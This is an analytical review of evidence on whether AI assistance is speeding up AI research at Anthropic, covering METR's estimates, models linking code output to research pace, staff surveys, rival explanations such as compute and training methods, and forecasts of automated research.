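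METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is too high an estimate of the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The overall judgement of "about 2" also draws on redacted evidence. Most but not all of the team shared that judgement, and it applies only to well-specified tasks.

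Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models do not fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this matched the points quite well. If both happened, part of the gain that METR's two lines show as faster research came from one unusually good model. dprkay also warned that the error bars are large, and that the index may tend to produce straight lines because benchmark makers keep reacting to new models.

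### Training compute and the 80% estimate

More training compute generally makes a model better. If compute grows by the same factor every year, it should add roughly the same number of points every year, so compute can explain a faster rise only if it began growing faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

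That removes one rival cause, but several remain. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. The company's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%. It based this on the interviews and internal data, much of it redacted, and called the judgement substantially uncertain. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster rise began.

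The 80% can mean two slightly different things. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add, AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed and would alone raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If the causes multiply, as in most growth models, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the total speed-up. If the causes multiply, AI's factor would be 1.2 if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.4 if it is three times.

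### From lines of code to faster progress

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic's count of merged code attracted more attention than any other number. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa worked out what this could mean for research, using his own assumptions, which some of his colleagues disagree with.

1. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes it took half of their time before AI, and writes research output as Y = c^β × n^(1−β), where c is code, n is all other work and β is the share of time spent on coding.
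2. If the other work stays the same and code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Kwa calls this researcher uplift.
3. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

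Eight times as much code therefore gives less than twice as much progress. Doubling progress would require an uplift of about 3.5. This also explains how Anthropic could deny in April that progress had doubled while its programmers were producing far more code.

The formula in the first step assumes a particular balance between code and other work. If code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, extra code should help less. Kwa tested this by varying σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

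| σ | Coding speed per hour needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ. When σ is low, sensible researchers spend less time coding, so they can only have produced eight times the code if AI made coding enormously faster, which frees hours for everything else. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code. Kwa points out that the two effects cancel so closely partly by luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4).

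The uplift is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 for simplicity. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same task, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

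On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI made the rest of the work just 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa settled on an estimate of about 2.5.

His note also has code output for the two previous quarters. The table puts all three through the same steps, ignoring wordiness.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Pace of research |
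|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

On these figures, AI help was too small in late 2025 to have nearly doubled the pace at once, which is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered then. By the summer of 2026, AI help could account for most of a doubling in the pace of research, though research is only one input to better models.

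### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Employees' estimates are much higher than these calculations suggest. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median answer was that AI had multiplied a person's output by four. In October, staff responded to informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

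Even the meaning of such an answer is unclear. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed a strict reading of the March figure, under which Anthropic would value its AI systems as much as having staff who did four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An employee who gets four times as much code written could honestly answer "four" but mean something much smaller than a fourfold speed-up in all their work.

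People also misjudge their own speed. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result, so it may apply less to Anthropic's staff, who have plenty of experience.

Repeating the trial has become harder because fewer developers agree to work without AI as it becomes more helpful. When METR (2026) ran a later version, some of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but neither result clearly differed from zero. METR thinks the true effect could be much larger, because many developers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI, so they withhold those tasks or don't take part.

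Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models could not automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at that point.

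### What to measure instead

METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and indicators that would change before people's impressions do. Kwa wants laboratories to measure code by its quality and usefulness instead of its length. He also wants to know how researchers divide their time. If they now spend a smaller share of their time coding, code and other work are hard to substitute for each other, and σ is below 1. He prefers total code output to coding speed as a measure, because output also reflects how much researchers choose to code, and so how valuable they find more code.

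Dividing a speed-up among its causes also requires records of the rival causes. dprkay's list includes the number of researchers working on capabilities, the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and spending on AI use per researcher. At OpenAI, the heaviest-spending tenth of researchers used at least $7,500 worth of AI a day in mid-August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. Spending can be a misleading measure of how much AI helps, because it also rises when people leave AI systems running on work of little value.

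Another approach is to look at results outside the laboratories. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such counts do not depend on people's impressions of their own productivity, but they measure AI's effect on research in general, which may be larger or smaller than its effect on AI research.

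### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started from METR's conclusion and asked how much AI must be helping each researcher if that conclusion is true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate and overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If they used to supply half of all progress, they now have to supply three times as much as before.) Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
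2. Better algorithms take both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not grown unusually fast, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra suggests that the uplift needed by now may be about 10.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many staff would help much less, because they would get in one another's way.

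The estimate is four times Kwa's, though his is from July and covers only help with code. Cotra notes that the estimate matches the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff surprisingly well. But the calculation assumes that AI caused all of the doubling, which makes the agreement less impressive. If something else caused half of the doubling, the AI uplift needed to explain the rest is much smaller.

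Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the change is plausibly attributable to AI. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, while a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. In November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

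The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, reacted just as strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which matches the calculation above that multiplies the causes. This is five months ahead of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

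A rapid approach to full automation is different from an explosion after it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. If METR is right, the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.

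The evidence on the middle link is less decisive. A doubling without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should instead change their mind about the last link, because progress did speed up and effort must then have turned into capability more easily than expected.

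### Did Anthropic simply catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The 2024 break in the overall trend was a break in OpenAI's trend, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size, with the slope doubling and then staying roughly constant. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

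Combined trends can easily mislead in this way. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

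The public index gives nostalgebraist's explanation some support. If AI help nearly doubled the pace at any laboratory with strong agents, OpenAI should have sped up a second time in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored close to the line fitted to earlier models. This test doesn't cover anything OpenAI has not released. METR's conclusion also still holds if the explanation is only partly right, because it already allows for other causes in late 2025.

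It is harder to explain why scores were still rising quickly a year later. A new training method can have lasting effects, as it did at OpenAI, so the persistence of the faster pace does not prove that AI took over as the cause. But AI help clearly grew during 2026. If it added to an existing speed-up, the pace should have increased again, unless the gains from reinforcement learning were running out or ideas were getting harder to find. dprkay suspects that the pace did increase, from about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 to about 2 times recently, but there are too few models to tell.

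### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

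Greenblatt's equation shows why. If labour and experimental compute both rise by the same extra factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% would leave AI labour with 44%. Counting the extra compute would also shrink the uplift in Cotra's calculation. If algorithms improve three times as fast and the two inputs matter equally, labour has to rise ninefold when compute stays on its previous trend, but only threefold when compute also rises threefold. A threefold uplift is close to Kwa's estimate.

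Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the conclusion depends on whether the company really expanded its compute that much. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that case the 44%, which measures only the direct contribution of AI labour, understates how much of the speed-up depended on AI. The 45% is the relevant figure for estimating what would happen if regulators capped experimental compute.

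### More copies or more able ones?

AI labour can increase because a company runs more, faster or cheaper copies of its models, or because each model is better at research. Only the growth in ability would resemble Good's loop, so even a firm figure for AI's share of the speed-up would not show that growing intelligence caused it.

Test results suggest that Claude's ability has grown. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. On the hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in six months. Because the training-code test stays the same, more copies working on other projects can't explain the faster code. A newer model might still do better partly by using more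 computation per attempt.

The interviews point more towards quantity. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, but now test many more ideas with AI help. Mythos's system card likewise attributed the benefit to engineering, not judgement. But the extra experiments may have become possible only once a model could implement them reliably, which then made it worthwhile to run more copies. In a revised version of his argument, Davidson also left open whether the speed-up came from stronger help with coding, better performance at research or something else.

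Separating the two would require a comparison that varies the model and the budget independently. The table gives invented numbers of useful experiments completed in a week.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 14 |
| Newer model | 30 | 60 |

Here a larger budget adds only 40% to the older model's output but doubles the newer one's. The rise from 10 to 60 could be split into a factor of 3 from ability and 2 from quantity if ability changes first, or 4.3 from ability and 1.4 from quantity if quantity changes first. So even perfect data might give only a range of splits, but they would show whether enough copies of the older model could ever have matched the newer one. A July survey by METR's Cunningham of ways to measure agents' ability covers measures of this kind, which track how performance changes with spending.

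The success rate of experiments would also be informative. If AI mainly adds labor, the number of experiments should rise while the share that leads to an improvement stays the same or falls, as people test less promising ideas. That share should rise, at least among ideas of similar difficulty, if models are getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic would need to record who proposed each experiment, which model carried it out, how much computing power it used and whether the result went into a later model.
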